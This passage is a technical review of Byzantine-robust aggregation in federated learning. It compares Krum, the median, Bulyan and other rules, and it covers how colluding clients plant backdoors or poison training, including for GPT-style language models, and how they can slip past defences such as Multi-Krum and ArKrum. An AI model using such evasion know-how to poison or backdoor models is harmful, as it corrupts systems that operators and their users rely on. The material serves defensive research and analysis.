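The bounds can be poor predictors of performance. *Fixing by Mixing* trained a digit classifier on very heterogeneous data with 17 clients, four of them adversaries, and tested each rule against five attacks. Without adversaries, accuracy was 98%. Under the worst attack, it was 10% with Krum, 19% with the coordinate-wise median and 27% with the trimmed mean. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, reached 58%, although it has the same proven bound as the coordinate-wise median.

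Nearest-neighbour mixing before the median raised the worst result from 19% to 75%. The proof for mixing says that it changes a coefficient of κ to at most

8f/(K − f) × (κ + 1)

For this experiment, the median's bound is 8.3 without mixing and 23 with it, so mixing weakened the guarantee even though it greatly improved results in practice. In a round of 100 clients, mixing improves the median's bound only if f is below 10. The paper's claim that the combination is optimal refers to how the error scales when the share of adversaries is small, and ignores constant factors.

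### The error that more training does not remove

*Fixing by Mixing* also proves how the coefficient affects a whole training run. Suppose that all clients take part in every round and compute exact gradients on their own data. Let G² be an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean. After T rounds, the best model found satisfies

squared length of the honest gradient ≤ 4κG² + 4L × (initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T

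where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The gradient is zero at a minimum of the honest clients' average loss, so its length shows how far training is from finished. The second term shrinks as training continues. The first has no T in it and stays the same however long training lasts.

For the median with 100 clients, the first term is at most 20G² when f is 10 and 144G² when f is 40. On heterogeneous data, no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/K) × G². If the server samples clients, the guarantee also requires b_t to stay within f in every round.

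In practice, clients compute gradients on random batches, which adds noise with some variance σ². *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025) gives a bound on the error of one aggregation that includes the terms

2σ²/H + 2κ(σ² + ω²)

where H is the number of honest clients and ω² measures the heterogeneity of their data. The first term is the ordinary noise of an average and shrinks as more honest clients take part. The second doesn't, unless κ falls. With 90 honest clients and Multi-Krum's bound of 2.6, the noise contributes 0.02σ² to the first term and 5.2σ² to the second.

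With worker momentum, the error caused by noise shrinks over more rounds. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the honest clients' running averages move closer together as training proceeds. Their proof covers any fraction of adversaries below one half but assumes all clients draw their data from the same distribution. For heterogeneous data, *Fixing by Mixing* proves that the noise term falls in proportion to 1/√T, while a term of 36κG² remains.

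### Heterogeneous data can lower the breakdown point

These theorems assume that honest gradients never differ by more than a fixed amount, however far the model is from a good solution. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even for simple regression. In its example, two clients train a model with one parameter, θ. One client's gradient is θ and the other's is 0, so the difference between them grows without limit as θ grows.

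They therefore let the average squared difference be as large as G² + B² × (squared length of the mean honest gradient). A larger B means that disagreement grows faster as the model moves away from the optimum. With this assumption, they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a bounded error once the share of adversaries reaches

1 / (2 + B²)

This is one half for B = 0, one third for B = 1 and one sixth for B = 2.

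The proof reduces the problem to another tie. With 100 clients and f = 30, suppose the losses of 30 clients pull the parameter strongly towards 0, and those of another 30 pull it strongly towards some distant value z. The other 40 have almost flat losses, so they barely affect the best value. The server knows that at most 30 clients are adversaries, but either group of 30 could be the adversarial one. The honest optimum is near z in one case and at 0 in the other. The flatter the losses of the 40, the farther z can be from 0.

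Below the new breakdown point, the excess loss in the worst case is at least

(1/(8μ)) × f/(K − (2 + B²)f) × G²

where μ is the smallest curvature of the honest clients' average loss. With 100 clients and B = 1, the middle factor is 0.14 for f = 10, 0.5 for f = 20 and 3 for f = 30. For B = 0, it is only 0.75 at f = 30. An operator who assumes that anything below one half is safe could therefore be wrong at 35%.

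These are again worst cases among all problems with the same B. In one test, Allouah and colleagues trained a regression model with seven honest clients, each with one data point, and three adversaries. Mixing followed by a trimmed mean succeeded against four attacks.

### Why a bounded error does not exclude a backdoor

All of these guarantees allow the output to differ from the honest mean by up to √κ times √V, and a backdoor may need less than that. In the experiment by Baruch and colleagues, 12 adversaries among 51 workers planted a backdoor under Krum with updates at most about 0.2 times √V from their estimate of the honest mean.

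A better proof could not have ruled out this displacement, because no rule can have a coefficient below 12/27, or 0.44, when 12 of 51 clients are adversaries. Even the best possible guarantee therefore allows a displacement of 0.67 times √V. Limiting the displacement to 0.2 times √V would require a coefficient of 0.04, which is impossible with more than one adversary among 51 clients. A rule might do better than its guarantee against a particular attack, but the operator can't rely on that.

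A model can also converge and still contain a backdoor, because the guarantee for the whole training run bounds only the gradient of the honest clients' loss. If those clients have no images with the trigger, a model with a backdoor can have the same loss on their data as one without.

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of backdoors that classifies attacks by the expected distance between malicious and honest updates. Outlier detection and robust aggregation work well when this distance is large. But any such defence that lets the model learn at all also lets through malicious updates that are close enough to honest ones.

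Attacks designed against 13 existing defences were tested in a system of 20 clients. Krum's condition allows eight adversaries in a system of this size, but four were enough to break all 13 defences, and one was enough to break some of them. A system can therefore satisfy Krum's condition and still acquire a backdoor. These adversaries were unusually well informed, since they knew the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending their own.

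The room for such attacks shrinks with √κ and √V, and operators can reduce both. In a system with few adversaries, sampling more clients allows a smaller f/K and so a smaller κ. Under Multi-Krum with 100 clients, lowering f from 40 to 10 reduces the permitted displacement by a factor of 2.6. Quadrupling the batch size would halve the part of √V that comes from noise, and momentum would reduce it further. Farhadkhani and colleagues found that momentum and a robust rule worked best together, and that each performed poorly against some attacks when used alone. These measures do not remove the part of V that comes from differences between clients' data.

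Fenaux and colleagues propose that, after aggregation, the server fine-tune the model on a small set of clean data to remove backdoors that get past the robust aggregation rule. Fine-tuning erases weak backdoors but not strong ones, so the rule only has to stop the strong attacks. With 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training data, fine-tuning removed a simple backdoor that one of 20 clients had planted in a CIFAR-10 classifier. The best combinations of robust rule and fine-tuning withstood every attack the researchers tried, including those by fully informed adversaries.

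The theory does not guarantee this success. A backdoor could be weak enough to pass the rule but too strong for fine-tuning to remove, and Fenaux and colleagues only conjecture that a good combination of the two leaves no such gap. The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that it could get these data from public sources or volunteers, or have a trusted client do the fine-tuning.

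## An experiment with one, two and three adversaries

A guarantee covers the worst possible attack, so it does not predict how much an extra adversary strengthens an ordinary attack. Kim and colleagues measured this on a small scale by comparing one, two and three adversaries in the 50-client system used as an example so far. They remarked that with more adversaries, one may be "chosen" (meaning sampled) more frequently for aggregation. This is correct, since the expected number of rounds with at least one adversary, out of 300, rises from 60 with one adversary to 109 with two and 149 with three. But their results are backdoor accuracies, which also depend on what the defence does with the updates it receives.

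### The set-up

The clients trained a small image classifier with 2.7 million parameters on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds. The backdoor was *semantic*: its trigger is a feature some photographs already have, rather than a mark the attacker adds. The adversaries wanted the model to classify cars as aeroplanes if they were green, had racing stripes or stood in front of a vertically striped wall. The researchers found 63 photographs of such cars and gave 48 to the adversaries and none to the honest clients. They randomly flipped and cropped the other 15 to produce test images for measuring backdoor accuracy.

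Each adversary trained its model on both the ordinary task and the backdoor, with a penalty for moving far from the current global model. It then scaled up its update by a factor of 10, or by a share of that factor if other adversaries took part in the same round. The researchers gave Multi-Krum the value of b in advance, and it kept K − b updates.

The two reported summaries of backdoor accuracy are its mean over the whole training run and its maximum over the rounds after the model first reached 85% accuracy on ordinary test images.

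### DifFense

Kim and colleagues' own defence, DifFense, compares the clients' models by their predictions on a handful of validation images. In each round, the server sorts the models into two clusters by these predictions and alters the images step by step to push the two clusters' predictions further apart. Models in the smaller cluster get a score equal to the distance between the clusters, and models in the larger cluster get one based on how spread out that cluster is. The server averages these scores over the image classes and excludes models with outlying scores. The server does not need to know b, but the method assumes that most clients are honest.

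The outlier test can miss four adversaries in a round of ten clients, a limit that Kim and colleagues do not mention. The test excludes a model if its score differs from the median by more than three times a typical deviation. Suppose that the clustering separates c adversaries from the other models for every class. The honest models then all have the median score, and the adversaries all deviate from it by the same amount, d. With ten clients, the formula sets the typical deviation to (c/10) × d, so each adversary deviates by 10/c times the typical deviation, however large d is. This ratio is 10 for one adversary, 5 for two and 3.3 for three, so the server would exclude them, but it is only 2.5 for four, which is below the threshold. The paper concludes that DifFense excludes any number of adversaries, but its experiments never included more than three.

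### The results

All figures are percentages.

| Rule | Maximum, b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | Mean, b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | 14.85 | 17.86 | 24.8 |
| Multi-Krum | 34.8 | 96.8 | 98.8 | 2.84 | 2.07 | 3.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 45.9 | 94.5 | 96.8 | 4.4 | 9.69 | 4.29 |
| DifFense | 10.5 | 11.9 | 15.5 | 0.41 | 1.15 | 1.94 |

Judged by the maximum, Multi-Krum and the median offered some protection against one adversary but almost none against two. Judged by the mean, however, Multi-Krum did slightly better with two adversaries than with one, and the median did about as well with three as with one. Kim and colleagues report one figure for each setting, without repeated runs or error bars.

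### What Multi-Krum discarded

The paper also reports how often Multi-Krum misjudged an update. With one, two and three adversaries, it discarded 8.23%, 16% and 27.17% of the honest updates and kept 0%, 0.8% and 0.48% of the adversarial ones.

The first set of figures follows almost entirely from the rule's settings. Multi-Krum discards b updates in every round. If these include all b_t of the sampled adversaries, the other b − b_t must be honest. An average round has 0.2b adversaries, so the share of honest updates that Multi-Krum discards is

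(b − 0.2b) / (10 − 0.2b)

or 8.2%, 16.7% and 25.5% for one, two and three adversaries. Apart from chance variation in sampling, these are minimums, because every adversarial update that the rule keeps takes the place of an honest one. The reported rates are close to them, although the last is nearly two percentage points higher.

This also shows that the researchers must have given Multi-Krum the number of adversaries in the whole system. If they had given it b_t instead, it would have discarded nothing in rounds without adversaries and hardly any honest updates overall.

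DifFense discarded fewer honest updates as b grew: 6.7%, 4.16% and 3.54%. Its clustering always produces a smaller group, and in a round without adversaries that group is honest. The share of such rounds fell from 80% to 64% and then 50% as the number of adversaries increased.

The experiment gives only weak evidence that discarding a quarter of the honest updates reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Multi-Krum's final accuracy fell from 90.0% with one adversary to 87.9% with three, but the median's rose from 85.9% to 88.9%, and DifFense scored 89.4%, 84.1% and 89.8% with one, two and three adversaries. Each figure comes from a single run, and the median's and DifFense's scores varied by more than the two points Multi-Krum lost.

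### One update can decide the maximum

Multi-Krum kept no malicious updates in the one-adversary setting, so the attack cannot have caused the maximum backdoor accuracy of 34.8%. The honest clients had never trained on cars with the trigger features, and at some point the model evidently mistook about a third of these cars for aeroplanes. DifFense detected every adversary in all three settings, so its maximums of 10.5% to 15.5% also arose without malicious updates. The test used only 15 photographs, so each accounts for 6.7 percentage points, which is more than the rise from 10.5% to 15.5%.

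With two and three adversaries, Multi-Krum's miss rates correspond to a few adversarial updates over 300 rounds, and possibly just one. A single update can be enough because Multi-Krum averages only eight updates when b = 2. If one of them comes from a lone adversary that scaled its update by 10, the model moves by 10/8, or 1.25 times, the change the adversary wanted. The jump in the maximum from 34.8% to 96.8% may therefore reflect the difference between keeping no adversarial updates and keeping one.

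Such a jump could occur even if Multi-Krum handled every update equally well whatever the number of adversaries, because a maximum over more attempts tends to be higher. Suppose Multi-Krum has a 0.8% chance of keeping each adversarial update. One, two and three adversaries send about 60, 120 and 180 updates over the whole run, so the chance that it keeps at least one is 38%, 62% and 76%, respectively. The maximum excludes the early rounds, which lowers all three chances, but they still rise with the number of adversaries.

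The maximum has some relevance for someone who will deploy the finished model, because training might end just after a successful attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues counted an attack as a success if it worked in a single round. But the maximum measures only whether an attack ever succeeded, while the mean also depends on how often it did and how long the backdoor lasted. Multi-Krum's maximum of 98.8% and mean of 3.6% with three adversaries are compatible if the backdoor worked briefly and then faded.

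### How far the mean can vary without an attack

The mean also has a problem, because it can vary considerably even when a defence excludes every adversarial update. Kim and colleagues tuned DifFense in tests with one adversary. In eight of these runs, counting the main one, the defence excluded every adversarial update, and mean backdoor accuracy ranged from 0.41% to 6.09%. Two of the eight had nominally the same settings, with 20 validation images from ten classes, and gave 0.41% and 5.34%. In another run, a badly chosen outlier test let every adversarial update through, and the mean was 14.34%, close to the 14.85% under plain averaging.

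Multi-Krum's three means and the median's values for one and three adversaries all lie within the range seen without malicious updates. The lack of a steady rise with b is therefore not evidence that extra adversaries are harmless. Only the median's 9.69% with two adversaries and the three values for plain averaging are clearly above this range.

### Three changes at once

When b rises in this experiment, the server samples an adversary in more rounds, it samples two or more in the same round more often, and those sampled together send smaller updates. These changes do not affect every rule in the same way.

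Under plain averaging, only the number of attacked rounds should matter, because adversaries that share a round have the same combined effect as one. The mean rose from 14.85% to 24.8%, which supports the claim that more frequent sampling strengthens the attack, but the number of attacked rounds rose more, to 2.5 times its original value. One possible reason for the gap is that the adversaries divided the factor by b even when they were alone in a round, which would have made most of their attacks too weak. The paper says the division depends on the number of adversaries "at an epoch", but it uses b for that number too.

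The size of a malicious value hardly affects the median as long as the value lies outside the honest ones, which leaves the first two changes as possible explanations. The expected number of rounds with two or more adversaries rises from 0 with one adversary to 11 with two and 29 with three, and a second adversary in a round more than doubles how far the median can shift. This could explain the jump in the maximum from 45.9% to 94.5%, but so could the additional rounds with a single adversary.

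Under Multi-Krum, all three changes matter, and the rule itself also changes with b, because it discards b updates and uses b in its scores. Dividing the scaling factor probably helped the adversaries less than one might expect. Suppose an adversary's unscaled update is as long as an honest one and unrelated to it in direction. With one adversary, scaling by 10 makes the squared distance from that update to an honest one about 50 times the squared distance between two honest ones. With two and three colluders, the ratio falls to about 13 and 6, but identical copies would need ratios below about 1.2 and 1.7 to be selected by Krum. The penalty for moving away from the global model would shorten the adversaries' updates and lower these ratios, but the low miss rates suggest that most of those updates remained easy to recognise. Multi-Krum is known to be weak against updates that stay close to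 the honest ones, and this attack mostly did not exploit that weakness.

A controlled experiment would change one of these factors at a time. With ten clients per round, it could have three parts.

| What varies | Values | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacked rounds | 60, 109, 149 | One adversary in each attacked round, scaled by 10 |
| Adversaries per attacked round | 1, 2, 3 | 60 attacked rounds, every malicious update scaled by 3.3 |
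| Scaling of each update | 10, 5, 3.3 | 60 attacked rounds with three adversaries each |

Multi-Krum would use f = 3 and keep seven updates throughout. Each part would need a run without adversaries, to show how often the model mistakes these cars for aeroplanes anyway. Measuring backdoor accuracy just before and just after each attacked round would separate the strength of an attack from the number of attempts. The experimenters would also have to repeat the runs with different random seeds. They would need about 25 runs per setting to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a 38% and a 76% attack success rate at the 5% significance level.

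### Two adversaries among six

*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* includes a comparison much closer to this design. Its clients use simulated sensor data to predict how many more operating cycles a jet engine has before it fails. In the larger of its two systems, six clients take part in every round, so a second adversary does not make attacks more frequent. Each adversary multiplies its own honest update by −10, whether it acts alone or with others. The researchers repeated every setting with five random seeds. The average prediction errors, in cycles, were as follows.

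| Rule | No adversary | One adversary | Two adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 16.5 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 16.7 | 19.5 | 84.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 16.4 | 18.6 | 37.3 |
| Krum with f = 1 | 18.4 | 19.2 | 20.6 |

The trimmed mean dropped one value at each end (f = 1), so it could not tolerate a second adversary and failed as completely as plain averaging. The failure was due more to the setting of f than to the rule. With six clients and f = 2, the trimmed mean averages the middle two values and is identical to the median.

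Against two such adversaries, the median becomes the average of the two honest values nearest to them. This doubles the error, which fits how far the median can shift when a third of the clients in a round are adversarial.

Krum's error barely changed, and the differences are within the variation between seeds. Setting f to 2, the true number of adversaries, made no difference either (the error was 20.8). But this attack is easy for Krum to reject. The adversaries scaled up two different updates, which put them ten times as far from each other as they would have been if honest, so neither improved the other's Krum score. Two colluders sending the same moderate update would be a harder test.

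A single run can be misleading in the smaller system, which has four clients. With one adversary, Krum's error averaged 23.8 over five runs. Four of the runs ended near 19, and the fifth ended near 41 because Krum had kept an honest client's update that fitted the data badly.

The measured success of a backdoor also depends on which round is reported. Kim and colleagues report the worst late round for backdoor accuracy, while the engine study reports each run at its best round, the one with the best predictions on test engines. In a further experiment with one adversary, each client kept part of its model private. The backdoor worked on 14% of trigger inputs in a run whose best round was the 11th, and on 100% in a run whose best round was the 45th. The researchers explain that the model had not yet learned the backdoor by the earlier round.

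They also varied the adversaries' share by adding honest clients. When a lone adversary was one of six clients instead of one of four, its backdoor's success rate fell from 95% to 46% under plain averaging, from 50% to 12% under the median and from 6% to 3% under Krum. The 46% figure has a standard deviation of 26 points across seeds, so its exact value is uncertain.

### When more adversaries make little difference

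Other experiments found no clear effect of the number of adversaries on defended models. In *Understanding Byzantine Robustness in Federated Learning with A Black-box Server*, Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2024) simulated 200 clients, sampled 40 per round and raised the share of adversaries from 2.5% to 10%. They used three attacks that did not require knowing the server's rule: random noise, flipped labels and the small coordinated shifts of "A Little Is Enough". Damage to undefended models increased with the share of adversaries, but damage to models defended by Krum, the median, the trimmed mean or Bulyan stayed at the same level.

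This agrees with the theory, because on average only one to four of the 40 clients in a round were adversaries. Over that range, the median's largest possible shift grows only from about 0.03 to 0.14 standard deviations. The experiment therefore does not contradict the much larger effects when adversaries make up a third or more of a round.

The measure of damage also makes the result more likely to stay level as adversaries are added. Zhao and colleagues subtract a model's accuracy under attack from the accuracy of plain averaging without an attack. For a robust rule, the difference includes any accuracy the rule loses when nobody attacks. If that loss is large, it can hide a small increase in damage from extra adversaries.

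Plain averaging also withstood flipped labels to some extent. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to client sampling, because some attacks need many malicious clients and continuous participation. To disrupt attacks further, they propose that the server secretly pick a different aggregation rule at random in each round, so that adversaries cannot tailor their updates to it. Against tailored attacks, this did better than any fixed rule that the adversaries knew. The advantage held when the researchers increased the system from 200 to 500 and 1,000 clients and kept 10% of them adversarial, which raised the number of adversaries from 20 to 50 and 100.

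The number of adversaries can also make little difference because one is already enough. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) tests an attack designed for Krum with one, two and three adversaries in every round. At the end of training, the backdoor worked on 98.2%, 98.2% and 100% of trigger inputs under Krum, and on 99.2%, 99.8% and 99.7% under Multi-Krum. The success rate with one adversary is so high that the experiment cannot measure what the second and third contribute. It shows that keeping b low does not by itself protect the model if the one remaining adversary knows the aggregation rule and takes part in every round.

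Varying the share of adversaries over a wider range produces clearer effects, even without collusion. *XFED* (2026) studies adversaries that do not coordinate and varies their share from 1% to 30%. Under SignGuard, another robust aggregation rule, the paper's measure of the attack's impact rose from 22.5 with 5% adversaries to 73.2 with 20%. The defence FoolsGold showed the opposite pattern, performing poorly against a few adversaries and improving as their number grew. FoolsGold reduces the influence of clients whose updates are unusually similar to each other. Kim and colleagues point out that it assumes there are several colluding adversaries, and a lone adversary has no partner whose updates resemble its own.

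### Language models

*FedLNS* (2026), which proposes a defence of that name, tested the same rules on a GPT language model. Clients trained the model on Wikipedia text, with similar data on every client. The paper measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next word or word fragment. When the share of adversaries increased from 0% to 40%, perplexity rose by 28% under plain averaging, 18% under the median, 17% under Multi-Krum and 36% under the trimmed mean. It rose by 48% when the only defence was a limit on the length of each update, and by 3% with FedLNS.

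Two of the defences thus deteriorated more than plain averaging did. But each percentage is relative to the same rule's result without adversaries, so a rule that starts out worse can appear more robust. The models also predicted text poorly. Even without adversaries, perplexity under FedLNS was 1,247, meaning the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 1,247 equally likely continuations. A well-trained model might respond differently to the same attack.

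*FedGraph* (2026) fine-tunes language models with ten clients, up to four of them adversaries that poison half of their data. Following earlier studies, all ten clients take part in each of the ten rounds. Adding an adversary therefore puts more poisoned updates in each round but does not make attacks more frequent, as in the engine experiment. The fourth adversary exceeds what Krum can tolerate with ten updates.

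*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) samples only three of ten clients per round, and three of the ten are adversaries. The probability that a round has two or three adversaries is 22/120, or 18%, so adversaries are the majority in about 18 of the 100 training rounds. No rule that only compares updates can reliably handle those rounds. Multi-Krum is also a strange choice for three updates, because with f = 1 its original score adds up K − f − 2 = 0 distances, which leaves nothing to compare unless the researchers modified the rule. Krum's condition allows three adversaries in a round of ten, which is the same 30% share, but it doesn't allow even one in a round of three. On a rule-based safety score, the model trained with Multi-Krum reached 60.2 on one combination of datasets, compared with 51.7 for plain averaging, but only 46.0 on another, compared with 49.4.

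## When the assumed number of adversaries is wrong, and defences that assume none

Most of the experiments described so far gave the defence the true number of adversaries, but a real operator has to guess that number, f. For Multi-Krum with the usual m = K − f, a lower bound on the harm from a wrong guess can be found by counting.

A round has K − b_t honest updates, and Multi-Krum keeps K − f updates. If b_t is greater than f, there are fewer honest updates than the rule keeps, so it keeps at least b_t − f adversarial ones. If b_t is less than f, the rule discards more updates than there are adversaries, so it discards at least f − b_t honest ones.

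Underestimating the number of adversaries is usually worse than overestimating it, because the adversarial updates that the defence fails to remove can have any size. Suppose that eight honest clients send 1 and two adversaries send 1,000. With f = 1, Multi-Krum has to keep one of the adversaries' updates, and the average of the nine kept values is 112. With f = 3, it discards both, along with one honest update, and the average is 1.

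### No fixed value fits every round

Even an operator who knows b can't choose an f that is right in every round, because b_t varies. The table gives the expected figures for 300 rounds of the 50-client system, with three adversaries and ten clients per round. The last two columns are minimums, since Multi-Krum may also keep an adversary's update in place of an honest one.

| f | Rounds where f is too low | Exactly right | Too high | Adversarial updates kept | Honest updates dropped |
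|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 151 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 29 | 119 | 151 | 31 | 151 |
| 2 | 2 | 28 | 271 | 2 | 422 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 298 | 0 | 720 |

Setting f to 0 is right most often, and it turns Multi-Krum into plain averaging. Setting f to the true b is right in only two rounds and discards a quarter of the honest updates. With f = 2, the server would keep about 300 of those honest updates but also accept at least two adversarial ones. That may be a bad trade-off, because a single accepted adversarial update could explain the jump in backdoor accuracy that Kim and colleagues measured.

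Krum is less sensitive to f, because it keeps one update whatever f is. Suppose the adversaries all send the same update, far from the honest ones. Krum then selects the update whose score includes the fewest long distances. An honest update's score includes b_t − f − 1 of them (or none, if this is negative), and an adversarial update's score includes K − b_t − f − 1. As long as K is at least 2f + 3, the honest score is lower whenever adversaries send fewer than half of the round's updates. This agrees with the aircraft-engine study, where two adversaries defeated the trimmed mean but not Krum, both with f = 1.

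### Multi-Krum in Flower

Flower is an open-source framework for building federated learning systems. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025), the operator separately sets the number of malicious nodes, which defaults to zero, and the number of updates to keep, which defaults to one. An operator who changes neither setting therefore gets Krum with f = 0.

Setting f = 0 does less harm than one might expect. In the idealised round used earlier, where all honest updates are equally far apart, three copies among ten updates win under f = 0 if their squared distance from the honest updates is less than 1.5 times the squared distance between honest updates. Under f = 3, the limit is 1.67 times. However, Krum's proof does not cover any adversaries when f = 0.

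More seriously, the documentation describes the first setting as the number of malicious nodes "in the system", which is b, but the code subtracts it from the number of updates in one round, as if it were f. The two counts agree only when every client takes part in every round, which is Flower's default.

In the system with 30 adversaries among 500 clients and ten clients per round, an operator who knows the total and enters 30 as f makes K − f − 2 equal to −22. The code doesn't check that K is at least 2f + 3 and replaces −22 with 1, so each score becomes the distance to the single nearest neighbour. Two colluders who send the same update then both score zero, and Krum keeps one of their updates even if it is far from every honest one. The server samples two or more adversaries in 11.6% of rounds, so the attacker would control the model completely in about 35 of 300 rounds, which the operator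 could have prevented by entering 3.

The number of updates to keep is also fixed for the whole run. If the operator sets it to seven and two of the ten sampled clients fail to reply, Multi-Krum discards one update instead of three. Flower also weights the kept updates by the number of training examples each client reports, whereas Blanchard and colleagues take a plain average. One adversary among seven kept clients has 14% of the weight in a plain average, but 45% under Flower's weighting if it claims five times as many examples as each of the others.

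### Bulyan with f = 1 and f = 5

Rodríguez-Barroso, Jiménez López and colleagues (2022), in *Survey on Federated Learning Threats*, measured how a wrong f affects accuracy under Bulyan. In the most damaging attack they tested, adversaries sent random weights, scaled up to replace the global model. The accuracies on handwritten digits were as follows.

| Adversaries in the round | Bulyan, f = 1 | Bulyan, f = 5 | Plain averaging |
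|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 30 | 95.9% | 93.7% | 9.9% |
| 5 of 30 | 9.9% | 93.7% | 9.9% |
| 10 of 50 | 9.9% | 95.1% | 10.0% |

An accuracy of 9.9% is no better than guessing among ten digits, so setting f too low made Bulyan useless. Setting it too high lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

The way Bulyan averages updates helps explain how f = 5 withstood ten adversaries. As originally described, Bulyan averages only K − 4f values for each parameter. With 50 updates and f = 5, it averages 30 values, which the 40 honest clients can supply. With 30 updates and f = 1, it averages 26 values, but if there are five adversaries, only 25 clients are honest, so every average includes at least one adversarial value. Some implementations leave out two more values, so the 25 honest clients could supply all 24 that remain. This does not explain every result, since Bulyan with f = 1 failed against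 a single adversary on Fashion-MNIST.

When Multi-Krum kept only 20 updates in the same tests, it discarded a third of the updates in the smaller rounds and three fifths in the larger ones. Its accuracy on the digits was still between 95.1% and 95.7%, about one point below plain averaging without an attack. An operator who is unsure of f can therefore sometimes discard far more updates than seems necessary with little loss of accuracy. The survey's clients held heterogeneous data, but the loss could be larger if only a few clients held the data for some class.

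### Estimating the count from the updates

Instead of guessing f, the server can try to infer it. Yang and Imam (2025), in *Secure and Private Federated Learning*, propose a variant of Krum called ArKrum, which makes a new estimate in every round:

1. The server computes the squared distance between every pair of updates.
2. For each client, it sorts the distances from that client's update and removes extreme ones. The cut-off is the median distance plus the gap between the median and the smallest distance.
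3. It splits the remaining list into a near part and a far part, at the point where the values deviate least from the mean of their own part. This gives an estimate of f for that client.
4. It computes each client's Krum score with that client's own estimate and finds the lowest.
5. It averages the updates closest to the winner, K − f of them according to the winner's estimate.

Suppose that ten clients include three adversaries, and that one honest client's sorted distances, starting with zero for itself, are 0, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 18, 19 and 500. Without step 2, the best split separates 500 from everything else, and the server would conclude that there is one adversary. Yang and Imam noticed this kind of underestimate in an earlier version of their method. With step 2, the cut-off is 20, the 500 disappears, and the split falls between 11 and 18, where it should. (The paper's text describes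 a lower cut-off, equal to the median itself, which would remove nearly half of the distances in every round. The figures here follow its pseudocode.)

Colluding adversaries might be able to exploit the separate estimates. If the three adversaries send identical updates, the near part of each one's list contains only the three copies, and the far part contains the seven honest updates. The estimate for an adversary is then f = 7, so its score counts only 10 − 7 − 2 = 1 distance, which is zero. ArKrum would choose one of the copies and average it with the other two. Capping the estimates at three, the most that Krum allows with ten updates, would prevent this, but the method's description does not include a cap.

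Yang and Imam tested ArKrum with 100 clients, 48 of them adversaries, on handwritten digits and on the sentiment of tweets. All clients took part in every round. Against random updates and added noise, ArKrum matched Multi-Krum, which was given the true number of adversaries. Both failed against flipped labels, whether or not the clients' data were similar. Yang and Imam suggest that the adversaries' updates clustered together and resembled honest ones.

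The number of adversaries in these tests was always 48, the maximum for Krum with 100 updates, so the tests don't show that the estimate follows the number of adversaries. A rule that always assumed the maximum would also have passed. In the noise attacks, the adversaries drew their noise independently, so they never sent the copies that could exploit the estimates. Yang and Imam leave coordinated attacks to future work.

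### Choosing among several rules

Another way to depend less on f is to run several defences at once. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes two hybrid defences for a server that knows neither the attack nor the number of adversaries.

In the first case, the server holds a small reference dataset. Every round, it applies each rule in a collection to the same updates, tests the resulting models on the reference data and keeps the one with the lowest loss. In the second case, the server has no reference data, so it treats the rules' outputs as a new set of updates and combines them with a final rule called FreqFed. FreqFed applies a cosine transform to each update, keeps the low-frequency part, clusters the results by direction and averages the updates in the largest cluster.

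The tests used 30 clients with heterogeneous data and a reference set of 100 examples. Up to half of the clients were adversaries, with access to all the clients' data. Averaged over the attacks, both hybrids lost well under ten percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when 30% to 50% of clients were adversaries. No single rule did well in every case. The hybrids also remained effective when two groups of adversaries used different attacks in the same round, and when the attack changed between rounds. On CIFAR-10, they took 1.3 to 1.6 seconds per round to combine the updates, four to five times as long as Krum.

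The second hybrid's success at 50% does not contradict the impossibility of guaranteeing a bounded error at one half, because that result concerns the worst possible attack. The number of adversaries, f, still matters because some of the rules that Yue and colleagues review, including Krum and the trimmed mean, need it as an input. If those rules were given the true value, so was the hybrid. A rule with the wrong f may do little harm if the server has reference data, because the server can then pick another rule's output. Without reference data, the bad output goes into the final clustering.

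FreqFed on its own had trouble when there were few adversaries. Under one attack it failed with 10% adversaries, because the clustering method merges a small group of poisoned updates with the honest ones, while a larger group is easier to separate. Testing such a defence only against many adversaries could therefore miss this weakness.

Yue and colleagues also designed an attack on their own defence. Colluding adversaries estimate the next global model and search near it for a model with poor accuracy. They then choose updates that would move an undefended average to that model and divide the work among themselves, so each adversary can send a smaller update when there are more adversaries. With 30% to 50% adversaries, this attack reduced the accuracy of the hybrid with reference data by 5 to 15 percentage points more than the other attacks did. In a test on Fashion-MNIST with 40% adversaries,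 larger reference sets reduced the damage.

### Trusted data on the server

Reference data can also help when adversaries are the majority, because the server no longer has to decide which of two groups is honest by comparing updates alone. Cao, Fang and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, FLTrust, in 2021. The server trains on a small clean dataset to produce a reference update, and gives more weight to clients whose updates point in a similar direction. Adversaries whose updates point the other way get little weight, even if there are many of them and they agree closely with each other.

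Later methods judge each client's model by its loss on the trusted data. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard clustering algorithm to split the losses into a low group and a high group, then averages the models in the low group. The method needs at least one honest client per round but does not need an estimate of f.

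With five adversaries among ten clients and similar data on every client, it reached 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67% without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST and MNIST, it reached 89% and 98%, within a fraction of a point of its accuracy without an attack. Multi-Krum, which was given the correct number of adversaries, did about as well in most cases. But under flipped labels, its accuracy on MNIST was only 50% and swung sharply between rounds, as one would expect if it sometimes picked the five honest clients and sometimes the five adversaries.

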